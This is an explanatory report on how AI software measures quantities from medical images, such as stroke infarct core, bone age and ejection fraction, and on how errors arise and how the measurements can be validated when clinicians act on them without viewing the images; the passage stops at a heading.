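# Human oversight of AI measurements from medical images that guide treatment without anyone viewing the images

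## Measurements that clinicians use without seeing the image

Hospitals use software to take measurements from CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound clips and tissue slides. The software returns a number, such as the volume of brain tissue that a stroke has destroyed or the maturity of a child's skeleton in years. Specialists have long made such measurements by hand while looking at the image. When software makes them, the number can appear alone on a phone or in the patient's record, and the clinician treating the patient may act on it without ever opening the image.

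The *source image* is the scan, X-ray, ultrasound clip or tissue slide from which the software computes the number. An *unreviewed measurement* is an AI-derived number used in a treatment decision when no qualified person has looked at the source image. Some numbers are safer to leave unreviewed than others, so oversight involves deciding which ones can go unreviewed and arranging another way to catch their errors.

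### One stroke, from scan to clot removal

A 50-year-old nurse arrived at a hospital in Kitchener, Ontario, at 7:30 a.m. on 9 December 2020, paralysed on her left side. She had last been well at 11 the night before. The hospital ran a plain CT of the head, a CT angiogram to show the arteries, and a CT perfusion scan, which follows injected dye through the brain tissue. Software from RapidAI processed the perfusion scan. At 8:00 Luciana Catanese, a stroke neurologist in Hamilton, came across the result while scrolling through email on her phone.

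According to RapidAI's *Rapid Hero Story*, she saw a large "mismatch", meaning that far more tissue was short of blood than was already dead. She contacted Kitchener before the usual telestroke consultation had begun and started the transfer. While the patient was on the road, the Hamilton team prepared the angiography suite and obtained her husband's consent. The patient arrived at 10:25 and had a second plain CT under the hospital's protocol, and the clot was out by 11:00. Three months later she had slight weakness in her left arm. The story is marketing, and companies don't publish the cases that went badly, but the sequence of events fairly represents how such software fits into stroke care.

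RapidAI's software computes a volume in millilitres, which the company's account omits. Practical Neurology's *RAPID Automated CT Perfusion in Clinical Practice* (2019) describes the method. A technician injects 40 mL of contrast dye, and the scanner images the same 8 cm of brain every one to three seconds for about a minute. The software picks out an artery and a vein, corrects for head movement, and uses the rise and fall of the dye to calculate how much blood flows through each pixel and how late it arrives. *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that pixels with less than 30% of the blood flow on the opposite side of the brain count as *infarct core*, the tissue that the stroke has already destroyed. Pixels with a delay of more than six seconds count as hypoperfused, meaning short of blood and at risk. The mismatch ratio is the hypoperfused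 volume divided by the core volume.

These volumes matter most for patients who, like the nurse, reach treatment between 6 and 24 hours after they were last well. DEFUSE 3, one of the two trials that opened this late window for clot removal, admitted patients with a core under 70 mL, a mismatch ratio over 1.8 and a difference of more than 15 mL between the two volumes. One of Buoso and colleagues' patients met these criteria, with a core of 57 mL inside a hypoperfused area of 224 mL, a ratio of 3.9. A core 13 mL larger would have ruled that patient out. Another patient, with a core of 88 mL inside a hypoperfused area of 136 mL, a ratio of 1.5, did not meet the core or ratio criterion.

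American guidance has since become less strict. The current guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), warns that strict cut-offs may exclude patients who would benefit. It now recommends clot removal for selected late-window patients with large cores, whom doctors can identify with a ten-point score read from CT. Its recommendation on the software is mild. In the late window, automated analysis "can be useful" if it is immediately available, according to the wording reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026).

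The nurse's number was not an unreviewed measurement, because a qualified person did look at images in this case. Catanese saw perfusion images on her phone, and a fresh CT preceded the procedure. A phone is an odd place to review the images, though. According to its Apple App Store listing, RapidAI's app provides compressed source images but is "not for diagnostic decision making", and the listing refers users to the hospital's own image system. The ambulance could also have set off if there had been no pictures, only a line of text with two volumes in it.

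### The chain from image to treatment

In a hypothetical heart clinic, a nurse scans patients with a handheld ultrasound probe, and software reports the *ejection fraction*, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

1. **Acquiring the image.** The nurse watches the moving picture on the screen, but with brief training may not know a poor view from a good one.
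2. **Selecting a view.** The software picks the clip that shows the ventricle from the right angle. In a conventional laboratory a sonographer makes that choice. Here nobody has to look, although the screen could display the chosen clip.
3. **Segmentation.** The software draws an outline around the ventricle at its fullest and at its emptiest. Anyone who can read an ultrasound could check this outline against the picture.
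4. **Computing the quantity.** The outlines yield two volumes, and the ejection fraction is (full volume − empty volume) ÷ full volume × 100. A person can check the arithmetic, but there is no longer anything to see.
5. **Sending the number.** It goes to the patient's record, with the clip or without it.
6. **Applying the threshold.** A clinician, or a rule in the record system, compares the number with the *treatment threshold*, the value at which the recommended treatment changes.
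7. **Choosing the treatment.** The cardiologist could still open the clip, provided that the clinic stored it. A family doctor who receives the same number may have neither the access nor the training.

Viewing the image at the first step gives less protection than it seems to, because the nurse sees the heart before the software has outlined anything. She can catch an unusable image but not a wrong outline. Viewing the image after the treatment decision is too late to help that patient. In Hamilton, a radiologist's report signed the next morning could not have changed the decision.

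A report can also give clinicians more evidence than the number without showing them the full scan. RAPID's reports include the curve of dye passing through the artery that the software chose. Practical Neurology explains that a jagged curve often means the patient moved, and a low, slow curve often means the dye arrived badly. A trained clinician can therefore catch some failures at the first step, acquiring the image, from the report alone.

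### What the number measures

The *measurand* is the exact quantity that the software should measure, and the name on the report does not always identify it. For "infarct core," RAPID counts tissue with under 30% of normal blood flow. Another vendor's program has used 25%, according to *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026), and a Siemens program uses blood volume by default instead of flow. Two programs can therefore disagree about one patient even when both work as designed. Thormann, Faltass and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of CT-perfusion software packages and validation with true infarct core*, ran the scans of 65 patients through two programs, one of them at three settings, and got median cores from 6.5 to 40.7 mL. The difference between the lowest and highest medians is more than twice the 13 mL that separated Buoso and colleagues' first patient from exclusion.

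Judging which program is right requires a *reference standard*, the best available value to compare with the software's number. Thormann and colleagues used the dead tissue visible on a CT taken 10 to 25 hours after clot removal. *Bias* is the average difference between the software's numbers and the reference standard, and the *limits of agreement* are the range that contains about 95% of those differences. The Siemens program, set to use the 30% rule, had a bias of only 6.6 mL, but its limits ran from 61 mL too low to 74 mL too high. A program with a small average error can therefore still be too inaccurate to use for an individual patient.

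A clinician who follows one patient over time also needs the *repeatability coefficient*, the smallest difference between two measurements of that patient that is unlikely to be measurement noise. One example is for *bone age*, the maturity of a child's skeleton in years as estimated from a hand X-ray. In *High-precision automated bone age*, Thodberg, Aksglaede and colleagues (2026) estimated that automated readings of repeated X-rays of one child would have a standard deviation of 0.08 years. The difference between two readings includes the noise of both, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.08 years. Doubling that to cover about 95% of chance differences gives a repeatability coefficient of 0.23 years. In their trial data from 90 boys, a steroid had advanced bone age by 0.24 years on average after six months. The effect is clear across the group, but a change of that size in a single child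 would barely exceed the repeatability coefficient.

### Sizes and scores

Opening the source image helps only if a person can check the measurement against it. A radiologist can measure an aortic diameter again by placing callipers on the same scan. Ejection fraction and bone age can also be reassessed, but this takes more work and readers disagree more.

Clinicians may be unable to check a score by looking at the image. Software might estimate a woman's probability of developing cancer from a mammogram, or a patient's risk of relapse from a slide of tumour tissue, using patterns that no radiologist or pathologist could point to. A person who opens the slide can see that it is blurred or shows the wrong tissue, but not that a risk of 0.7 should have been 0.4. Finding out whether such a score is accurate requires following many patients over time, so having someone look at the image is a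 much weaker safeguard for a score than for a size.

Some measurements can be only partly checked by looking at the images. For example, software can estimate blood flow from a heart CT by outlining the coronary arteries on the scan and then simulating the flow of blood through them, as *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (2025) describes for England's health service. A reader can check the outline but can't see the simulated drop in pressure on the scan, though a cardiologist can measure the drop directly with a wire inside the artery. Perfusion volumes in stroke are similar. Buoso and colleagues show an 81-year-old whose plain CT looked normal while the software mapped 128 mL of brain short of blood. A doctor checking that figure against the plain scan would have found nothing to support it, but the angiogram, which showed a blocked artery, would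 have confirmed that blood flow was blocked.

### Assisting, replacing or extending the reader

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022) use a scheme from the imaging researcher Bram van Ginneken to classify imaging AI by its relation to the radiologist. AI that *assists* leaves the reading to the radiologist, AI that *replaces* does the reading itself, and AI that *extends* derives information that a human would not routinely extract from the image.

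Their own example, BoneXpert, is designed as a replacing program. The Danish company Visiana has sold it since 2009 for measuring bone age. It finds the bones of the hand and wrist, estimates an age for each, discards the outliers and averages the rest. It gives no result if fewer than eight bones remain. Withholding a result when internal checks fail is called *self-rejection*. Without it, a replacing program can give a wrong result with no warning, which is called *silent failure*.

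Extending programs are an awkward case for the definition of review. In *AI-Based screening for thoracic aortic aneurysms in routine breast MRI* (2025), a neural network measured the aorta on 5,057 breast MRI examinations and flagged an aneurysm when the diameter reached 45 mm in the ascending part or 35 mm in the descending part. In routine care a radiologist would read every such scan, so the aortic diameter strictly meets the definition of a reviewed measurement. But that radiologist is looking for breast cancer and may never have examined the aorta.

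The three labels describe what the maker intended, but actual use can differ. Most BoneXpert customers still have radiologists read every X-ray, although the program is designed to replace that reading. A program meant to assist a reader replaces the reader in practice whenever the treating doctor gets the measurement first and acts on it without waiting for the reader.

### Where unreviewed use is documented, and where it is only possible

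Bone age is the clearest documented case. In Thodberg and colleagues' 2022 survey of radiologists in Europe who had BoneXpert, 17% of the 97 respondents said that they no longer look at the image in their routine work. Staff at Visiana, which makes BoneXpert, ran the survey, and it did not establish whether the doctor treating the child looked at the X-ray instead.

Some ultrasound software is designed to estimate gestational age without an expert. Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system for gestational age*, describe midwives in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa who, after a day's training, follow a video to pass a handheld probe over a pregnant woman's abdomen six times, without aiming for any particular view. The software immediately returns the age of the pregnancy, and the result "does not require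 expert review or interpretation". The age matters because women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, should ideally start aspirin before 20 weeks. Every woman in the study also has a conventional scan by a sonographer, because the study is testing whether the software is accurate enough. In London, Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, similarly compared software with two experienced sonographers.

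Doctors can open scans from home eye scanners on a web portal, but they may have no prompt to do so. Patients with neovascular macular degeneration, in which fluid leaks into the retina, can scan their own eyes daily. Software measures the fluid and alerts the doctor when it exceeds a set volume, commonly 10 nanolitres. *Personalizing Personalized Medicine* (Weng, Blinder and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study in which using that threshold for every patient caught 76.6% of the changes that expert graders identified, while thresholds fitted to each patient caught 99.1%. If the fluid stays below the threshold, the doctor gets no alert and may not view the scan until the next appointment. The intended use in Notal Vision's *Press Releases* excludes treatment decisions, and Innolitics' *Notal Vision Home Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) System*, a page on the device's US clearance, describes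 an ophthalmologist reviewing the results. Yet Weng and colleagues describe a 600-eye trial that is testing eye injections guided by the home scanner, with the threshold at 10 nanolitres.

Handheld heart ultrasound has the same asymmetry. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (2026) covers a study of 587 outpatients with suspected heart failure, in which fully automated analysis identified 61% of those with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The proposed use is to rule out heart failure. Patients with a low or uncertain measurement would have a full examination, where a specialist sees the heart, but nobody would review the reassuring measurements, which would include the missed cases. The software also often fails to produce a measurement. In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (2025), it reported an ejection fraction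 for 61% of handheld scans, while two human readers averaged 76%. In *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients* (2025), novices obtained automated ejection fractions in intensive care, and *Serial assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction* (2025) discusses future use of scanners by the doctors and nurses who decide treatment. None of these papers documents treatment based on an unreviewed measurement, but everything needed for it already exists.

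Elsewhere, a specialist normally sees the image before anyone acts on the measurement. Doctors in England order the blood-flow estimate only after the heart CT has shown a possibly significant narrowing. They then use a ratio of 0.80 to guide the decision on catheterisation, though *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* (2026) cautions against treating that value as a rigid cut-off. In *Evaluation of clinical performance of artificial intelligence-assisted measurement of thoracic aortic diameter* (2026), radiologists operated the software, which cut an expert's median time per patient from 496 to 272 seconds. Ryer, Salzler and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Digital Surveillance for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Detection, Longitudinal Tracking, and Management*, describe a Pennsylvania health system that tracks 8,464 patients by aortic diameter. Its software searches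 the text of radiologists' reports, and a vascular team decides what to do. The health system also has a program that measures the aorta directly on CT, but the researchers used it only to check their list of patients.

Many stroke centres already use stroke software routinely, including when deciding whether to transfer patients between hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* (2026). Buoso and colleagues insist that nobody should interpret the volumes it measures in isolation. The warning suggests that some doctors do, but it doesn't show how many.

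| Number | Treatment threshold | Decision | Who normally sees the image | Unreviewed use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct core | Under 70 mL, with mismatch ratio over 1.8 (late-window trial) | Clot removal at 6–24 hours | Stroke neurologist, radiologist | Possible | Prabhakaran and colleagues |
| Bone age | None fixed; changes under 0.23 years may be noise | Assessing the effect of growth treatment | Radiologist, in most hospitals | Documented | Thodberg and colleagues, 2022; Thodberg and colleagues, 2026 |
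| Ejection fraction, handheld scan | 40% | Referral for full heart ultrasound | Person scanning; a specialist if the number is low or uncertain | Possible | *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* |
| Blood-flow estimate from heart CT | 0.80 | Catheterisation | Doctor who reads the CT | Possible | *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* |
| Abdominal aortic diameter | 3.0 cm; 4.0 cm (one health system) | Ultrasound every two years; surgical referral | Radiologist | Possible | Ryer and colleagues |
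| Gestational age, untargeted sweeps | 20 weeks | Aspirin against pre-eclampsia | Midwife; no expert | Intended, under study | Swarray Deen and colleagues |
| Retinal fluid, home scanner | Commonly 10 nL | Alert to the doctor; eye injection in a trial | Ophthalmologist, on a web portal | Possible | Weng and colleagues |

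## How a measurement comes out wrong

Most wrong measurements show no sign of being wrong. A clinician who reads "30 mL" can't tell from the number that the infarct core is really 80 mL. Errors can enter at every step between the scan and the treatment. A clinician who opened the source image would see some of these errors immediately but couldn't detect others from it.

| What goes wrong | What the clinician sees | What the image would show |
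|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient data in the image header | A plausible number that belongs to someone else, or has the wrong scale | Perhaps anatomy that doesn't match earlier scans; a scale error is hard to see |
| Movement, or dye that arrives late or thinly | A false volume, or no result | Patchy abnormalities that follow no artery; a low, slow dye curve |
| Wrong structure outlined | A plausible number | An outline around the wrong thing |
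| Patient unlike those in the validation studies | A plausible number | Often the reason: an old stroke, a narrowed artery, fluid in the abdomen |
| New software version or changed setting | A plausible number that the old version would not have given | Nothing unusual |
| Wrong unit, label or field | Sometimes an absurd value, sometimes a believable one | Anatomy that doesn't fit the number |

### The data attached to the image

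Every medical image file has a header that holds the patient's name, birth date and sex, along with the scanner's settings. Suppose the nurse in the invented heart clinic forgets to close one patient's file before scanning the next. The ejection fraction is then correct for the heart that was scanned but goes into the wrong person's record. A cardiologist who compared the clip with older ones might notice that an artificial valve visible in those was missing, but a family doctor who received only the number would see no sign of the error.

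A wrong entry for sex can make a bone age measurement wrong even when the X-ray belongs to the right child, and the X-ray would still look normal. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the software needs the child's sex to turn the shape of the bones into an age.

The header also gives the size of each pixel in millimetres. If that size is 10% too large in all three directions, every volume comes out 33% too large, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33. The 57 mL core in Buoso and colleagues' first patient would become 76 mL and exceed the 70 mL limit. The patient's mismatch ratio would stay at 3.9 because both volumes grow by the same factor, and an ejection fraction would be unchanged for the same reason.

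### From contrast flow to a volume of dead tissue

Most of the published evidence on failures concerns stroke perfusion software, so its calculation is worth following closely. For each voxel, a small block of brain, the software relates the local dye curve to the curve in the artery that it picked out:

C(t) = F × ∫ A(s) R(t − s) ds

where A is the artery's curve, C is the voxel's curve, F is the blood flow, and R(t) is the share of the dye still in the voxel t seconds after it entered. A and C come from the scan. The software solves for F × R, a step called deconvolution. The height of the solution's peak gives the blood flow, and the time of the peak, called Tmax, gives the delay.

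CT can't reliably measure this flow in absolute terms, so RAPID's 30% limit is relative to the opposite side of the brain. The software can only assume that side is normal, as Zedde, Merlino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Computed Tomography Perfusion in Suspected Ischemic Stroke*. The core is the total volume of the voxels below the 30% limit. The program infers tissue death from about one minute of blood flow rather than detecting it directly, and the inference fails if the head moves, the dye arrives badly, or the comparison side isn't healthy.

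### Movement and poor contrast

*Computed Tomography Perfusion Data for Acute Ischemic Stroke Evaluation Using Rapid Software* (2020) reviewed 176 consecutive stroke patients and found that automated processing failed in 20 of them (11%). Of the 15 failures with a listed cause, 11 were due to movement, two to streaks across the image, and two to poor arrival of the dye.

When the software detects such a fault, the team loses some time but can fall back on the plain CT and the angiogram. *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion* (2025) cites studies in which perfusion programs missed the fault and issued reports that a radiologist had to correct.

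The EXTEND trial tested alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that can cause bleeding in the brain, between 4.5 and 9 hours after a stroke began. It used RAPID's volumes to decide who could enter. In *Does variability in automated perfusion software outputs for acute ischemic stroke matter?*, Bivard, Churilov and colleagues (2021) put the scans of all 225 patients through a second program. In seven patients, the second program detected no area of poor blood flow where RAPID had detected one. Experts reviewed the raw images and attributed the false lesions to movement in three cases, a poor contrast injection in two and other CT artefacts in two. The seven patients had entered the trial partly because of these false lesions.

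Smaller artefacts are much more common and usually harmless. *Multicenter Volumetric Assessment of Artifactual Hypoperfusion Patterns using Automated CT Perfusion Imaging* (Siegler, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) examined 60 patients with a blocked large artery at the front of the brain, drawn from 410 consecutive patients scanned for suspected stroke. Two readers compared RAPID's map of tissue with delayed blood flow against each patient's symptoms and blocked artery. In 26 patients (43%), the map included tissue that neither the symptoms nor the blocked artery could explain. This false part had a median volume of 12 mL and typically made up 8% of the total, though it reached 64% in one patient. Subtracting it changed the classification of only one patient, whose mismatch ratio fell from 2.04 to 1.40.

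The figure of one patient in 60 is reassuring only for patients like these, who all had a blocked large artery. A false 12 mL hardly matters next to a large genuine lesion, but in someone with a small stroke, or no stroke, the same artefact could be the whole measured lesion. EXTEND required only 10 mL of salvageable tissue, so an artefact of median size could have met that criterion alone.

A trained reader has a fair chance of spotting these errors. According to Buoso and colleagues, movement tends to produce patchy abnormalities that don't match the territory of any artery, and the software's motion-correction graphs show when the head shifted. A clinician who receives only two volumes in a text message can't see the pattern of abnormalities or the graphs.

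### The wrong structure outlined

The portable bladder scanner, an older hospital device, has the same weakness. It uses ultrasound to estimate how much urine the bladder holds, and nurses use the figure to decide whether a patient needs a catheter. It works well in ordinary surgical patients. *Non-invasive bladder volume measurement for the prevention of postoperative urinary retention* tested the decision at a limit of 500 mL, and one scanner model was right in 100% of cases below the limit and 91% of cases above it.

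Bladder scanners can also measure other fluid in the abdomen as urine. Janardanan, Moussa and James (2019), in *False positive bladder scan in ascites with anuria*, describe an 87-year-old man with cirrhosis and a swollen abdomen. The scanner indicated urine, but the catheter drained none. The device had measured ascites, fluid that collects in the abdominal cavity. *False Elevation of Volume Determined by Bladder Scanner Secondary to Bowel Obstruction* reports the same error with fluid in a blocked bowel, lists ovarian cysts and fibroids as other causes, and cites false-positive rates as high as 9%. In the bowel case, the false reading suggested an unnecessary catheter and obscured the diagnosis, but a doctor looked at the abdomen with ordinary ultrasound and recognised the likely obstruction.

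In the invented heart clinic, the equivalent would be an outline that strays from the left ventricle into the chamber above it. Someone viewing the clip with the outline drawn on it would notice the mistake in seconds, but they wouldn't notice it from the percentage alone, because many sick hearts have that ejection fraction.

### Patients unlike those in the validation studies

The man with ascites also shows how a device that performs well in one group can fail in another. Zedde and colleagues point out that researchers derived most perfusion thresholds from patients with a blocked large artery that doctors reopened early and completely. In one set of results they report, automated maps detected 56.1% of strokes in the brain's outer layer and 25% of those at the back of the brain, but only 5.9% of small strokes deep in the brain. When readers examined all the perfusion maps together, detection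 of the deep strokes rose to 42.4%.

When an artery has been narrowed for years, the tissue it feeds has a poor blood supply and dye arrives there late, so the software can count much of that tissue as newly at risk. An old stroke on the other side of the brain leaves no healthy region for comparison.

Accuracy studies often leave such patients out. *Imaging-to-recanalization delay influences perfusion CT threshold calibration for follow-up infarct volume estimation* (Karhi, Palm and colleagues, 2026) began with 555 patients who had undergone clot removal and excluded 131 because of chronic narrowing in the neck or skull. The exclusion was sensible for the study's question, but it removed almost a quarter of the patients. A hospital that installs the program will scan people like them every week and get volumes for them too.

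### A core of zero beside visible damage

The software sometimes reports a core of 0 mL in a patient whose plain CT already shows dead tissue. Blood can return to tissue after it has died, either because the clot has partly dissolved or because neighbouring vessels have opened up. Flow then rises above 30% of normal, and the software does not count those voxels as core.

Busto, Scola and Fainardi (2023), in *Computed tomography perfusion ischemic core underestimation*, call this a "perfusion scotoma" (a scotoma is a blind spot). Their patient, an 82-year-old man, had a large area of damage on plain CT at his local hospital. Three and a half hours later, at a stroke centre, the clot had partly cleared and the software measured the core at 3.8 mL, with 108.5 mL of tissue at risk. A clinician who had only those two figures would have thought him an ideal candidate for treatment.

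It is not rare for software to report a core of 0 mL when a plain CT shows damage. In *Noncontrast CT versus Perfusion-Based Core Estimation in Large Vessel Occlusion*, Siegler, Messé and colleagues (2020) studied 177 patients who had clot removal and found a core of 0 mL in 54 of them (31%). Of those 54, 70% had visible damage on plain CT, scoring below 10 on a ten-point scale where 10 is a normal scan. Many of them probably lost only a point or two, but the software gave a core of zero to three of the 28 patients in the study who had extensive damage (scores below 6). Because every patient in the study was treated, it can't show how often a false zero changed a decision.

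*Underestimation of Follow-Up Infarct Volume by Acute CT Perfusion Imaging* (Demeestere, Verhaaren and colleagues, 2025) compared the perfusion core with a later MRI in 109 patients whose arteries doctors had fully reopened. The core was too small by 14 mL on average. The median shortfall was 17 mL in patients scanned after six hours and 7 mL in those scanned earlier, so the error is larger in the patients for whom the volumes matter most. In the late group, the plain CT already showed a median of 25% of the tissue that the perfusion core had missed, compared with 3% in the early group. Adding the damage on plain CT to the perfusion core reduced the average shortfall to 3 mL, but its standard deviation fell only from 36 to 32 mL.

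The clearest evidence that a zero is false appears on a different scan from the one the software analysed. Staff could therefore follow a hospital rule to look at the perfusion images and still miss the error.

### A new version or a changed setting

In Thormann and colleagues' comparison, the later CT scans showed a median of 7.3 mL of dead tissue. The Siemens program gave 24.3 mL with the 30% blood-flow rule and 40.7 mL at its default setting. Ticking a box to add a smoothing filter cut the default result to 18.1 mL, and a clinician could not tell from the pictures whether someone had ticked the box.

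That default, which relied on blood volume, has since changed. Karhi and colleagues used a later version of the program, for which Siemens recommends counting tissue as infarct core if its blood flow is less than 20% of normal. Siemens chose 20% because the 30% rule produced much larger cores in its program than in RAPID. A hospital that upgrades may therefore get a different core size from an identical scan, and one that copies the 30% figure from a trial into another vendor's program will not reproduce the trial's measurement.

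Karhi and colleagues also found that the threshold that best matched the final damage depended on how long the patient waited for treatment. When doctors fully reopened the artery within 100 minutes of the scan, thresholds of 20% and 22% tied for the best match. When the limit was 120 minutes, 24% matched best. The differences are small and the researchers call them exploratory, but a plausible reason is that tissue keeps dying during the wait. No threshold can account for this delay at the time of the scan, because nobody knows yet how long it will be.

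### When two vendors' programs disagree

When Bivard and colleagues measured the EXTEND scans with a second program, autoMIStar, 29 of the 225 patients (13%) did not meet the trial's own criteria. These were the seven with false lesions, 13 with an area of poor blood flow under 10 mL, and nine with a core over 70 mL.

These patients' outcomes suggest that the second program was often right. Of the 13 with small lesions, 11 made an excellent recovery. None of the nine with large cores had a good outcome, and two died of brain haemorrhage after receiving alteplase. Among the 196 patients who still qualified, 40% of those given alteplase recovered with little or no disability, against 28% of those given placebo. In the whole trial, the figures were 35% and 30%.

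The result is weaker because the researchers did the analysis after the trial had ended, and one of them had a research partnership with Apollo Medical Imaging, which makes autoMIStar. More importantly, the trial included only patients who had qualified on RAPID's measurements, so applying autoMIStar could only remove patients. Nobody knows how many of the patients excluded using RAPID would have qualified using autoMIStar. autoMIStar also corrects for dye that arrives late and spread out after a detour through small vessels. In theory that correction makes the measured core smaller, yet in nine patients the core was larger than RAPID's measurement. Bivard and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences in smoothing and motion correction, which the vendors don't disclose.

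A larger comparison seems to point the other way. In *Multicenter comparison using two AI stroke CT perfusion software packages*, Alwood, Meyer and colleagues (2024) processed 362 cases from four institutions with both RAPID and a Viz.ai program. Viz.ai's core volumes averaged 8 mL larger and its at-risk volumes 18 mL larger, but thrombectomy eligibility under the DEFUSE 3 criteria did not differ significantly. Carey, in *AI stroke software differences don't affect thrombectomy eligibility*, reports that the scans came from ten machines by four makers and that one model, the Canon Aquilion One, accounted for most of the difference in volumes. At one centre with that scanner, eligibility was 7% higher with Viz.ai.

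The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in Alwood and colleagues' study had a blocked large artery, and such patients often have volumes so far from any limit that a shift of 8 mL doesn't affect their eligibility. EXTEND admitted people with much smaller lesions, some of them close to the 10 mL minimum. The studies also compared different pairs of programs. A comparison of overall eligibility can hide disagreement about individuals, because patients whom only one program accepts cancel out those whom only the other accepts.

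*Comparative validation of automated perfusion analysis software for ischemic penumbra estimation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared RAPID with a program from the Korean company JLK on MRI scans. Some of the researchers work for JLK. Among 163 patients assessed against the DEFUSE 3 criteria, 62 were eligible by RAPID's measurements and 73 by JLK's. The two programs gave different results for 19 patients, of whom 15 qualified only with JLK's program and four only with RAPID. In 13 of those 15, RAPID had measured the core at more than 70 mL, even though the average difference in core volume between the programs across the whole study was just 4 mL.

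In both EXTEND and this Korean study, the choice of program changed the answer for about one patient in eight. That rate is a better guide to the risk for an individual than the average difference in volume or the lack of a significant difference in totals.

### Impossible values and believable ones

The record system can also display a correct measurement wrongly. An aorta of 45 mm might appear as 45 cm, which is obviously an error. A mislabelled field is more dangerous because the value can look plausible. Fractional shortening, an older measure of left ventricular function, is normally around 30%, but an ejection fraction of 30% means serious heart failure. If the record system put the first value in the field for the second, a healthy patient could start on heart-failure drugs even though the ultrasound clip showed a heart beating normally.

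Even absurd values can go unnoticed when nobody checks for them. In *Machine Outputs Must Be Checked* (2021), Kellner and Urbach objected to a study by Psychogios and colleagues that had compared four vendors' perfusion programs in 182 patients. The study reported that VEOcore overestimated the core by an average of 13.4 mL relative to RAPID. In a supplementary graph, Kellner and Urbach found one patient for whom the two programs differed by about 2,131 mL, which is more than the volume of a whole brain. That single value shifts the average across 182 patients by nearly 12 mL. They estimated that the average difference would have been 1.5 mL without it, which would have removed the basis for the study's warning against using VEOcore in the late window.

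Kellner and Urbach also objected that the study had judged the programs by how well their volumes predicted patients' recovery, which they thought too crude a test. They wanted a comparison with MRI after doctors had reopened the artery. Both work in Freiburg, where VEOcore's maker is also based, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A simple automatic limit would have caught a core measured at two litres, but not an error of 20 mL.

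### What the 70 mL limit means now

The harm from a wrong core volume also depends on what doctors do with it, and that has changed. DEFUSE 3 excluded patients with cores over 70 mL because doctors expected treatment to be futile or dangerous once so much brain had died. *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke* adds that researchers needed to prove that clot removal worked at all, because three trials had shown no benefit in 2013. Since then, six randomised trials have tested the procedure in patients with large cores. Five were positive and one was neutral.

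*Endovascular Thrombectomy for Acute Ischemic Stroke Due to Large Vessel Occlusion* (Alkutbi, Almohammed and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies, five of them randomised trials, with 2,252 patients in total. Patients who had clot removal were 2.64 times as likely to be living independently after three months. Symptomatic brain haemorrhage was 1.36 times as common, but the confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 2.11, so the data don't establish an increase and can't rule out a doubling. The balance of benefit and harm is less certain for patients treated late, since the trials don't fully agree on safety and deaths in this group (*Advances in Reperfusion Therapy and Cytoprotection for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, 2026).

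According to *Effectiveness of endovascular thrombectomy in large-core ischemic stroke* (2026), the current American guideline's recommendation for large cores applies to certain patients under 80 who score 3 to 5 on plain CT, so it doesn't depend on perfusion software. A core wrongly reported as 76 mL could once have excluded a patient from thrombectomy, but under this guideline it shouldn't do so by itself. Most of the disagreements that Kim and colleagues counted would therefore matter less today. They would still matter in a hospital that hasn't updated its protocol, or for a patient who falls outside the new criteria.

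Prabhakaran and colleagues support giving clot-dissolving drugs to selected patients between 4.5 and 9 hours after stroke onset, and a mismatch on perfusion imaging is one way to select them. For that decision, a false lesion of 12 mL can still make a patient look treatable.

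## Validating the measurement for the treatment decision

Before relying on measuring software, a hospital can estimate how often the software's measurements will lead to the wrong treatment. It has to test the software for the specific treatment decision, because the same software can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes much of the method in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), its non-binding guidance for medical device manufacturers. Hospitals can follow most of it too.

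The FDA recommends more thorough testing for software whose output the user can't correct. An expert who checks each result will notice most gross errors. Without that check, the testing has to show that gross errors are rare. The FDA classes products by their design, but a hospital should treat a program as fully automatic if its staff don't open the image.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to set acceptance criteria before comparing their results against them. A hospital that sees the results first can too easily decide that whatever error it found is tolerable.

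The guidance doesn't cover clinical validation, which means checking whether a correct number is useful for treating patients. In the FDA's example of a narrowed artery, the guidance covers calculating the percentage of narrowing from two diameters, but not linking that percentage to the probability of a cardiac event.

### The quantity and the decision

The invented heart clinic refers patients for an implanted defibrillator, a device that stops dangerous heart rhythms, if their ejection fraction is 35% or below. The measurand is the ejection fraction at rest, averaged over several heartbeats. Once the clinic has written down the measurand and the decision, it knows what kind of test it needs. Its own nurses must scan the patients with handheld probes, and the test must include many patients with ejection fractions on each side of 35%. Good results from experienced sonographers using full-size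 machines would be weak evidence of how the software performs at the clinic.

Cancer researchers face the same task with tumour measurements. Andrews, Arul and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging AI-Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools on Radiological Images* that nobody yet knows how closely AI programs agree when they apply RECIST, the standard rules for measuring tumours on scans. They consider it much riskier to use such a measurement to treat a patient than to judge a drug in a trial, because the trial result doesn't directly affect the patients whose scans went into it. Random errors also partly cancel out across the hundreds of patients in a trial, but not when one patient's treatment depends on a single measurement.

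### An imperfect reference standard

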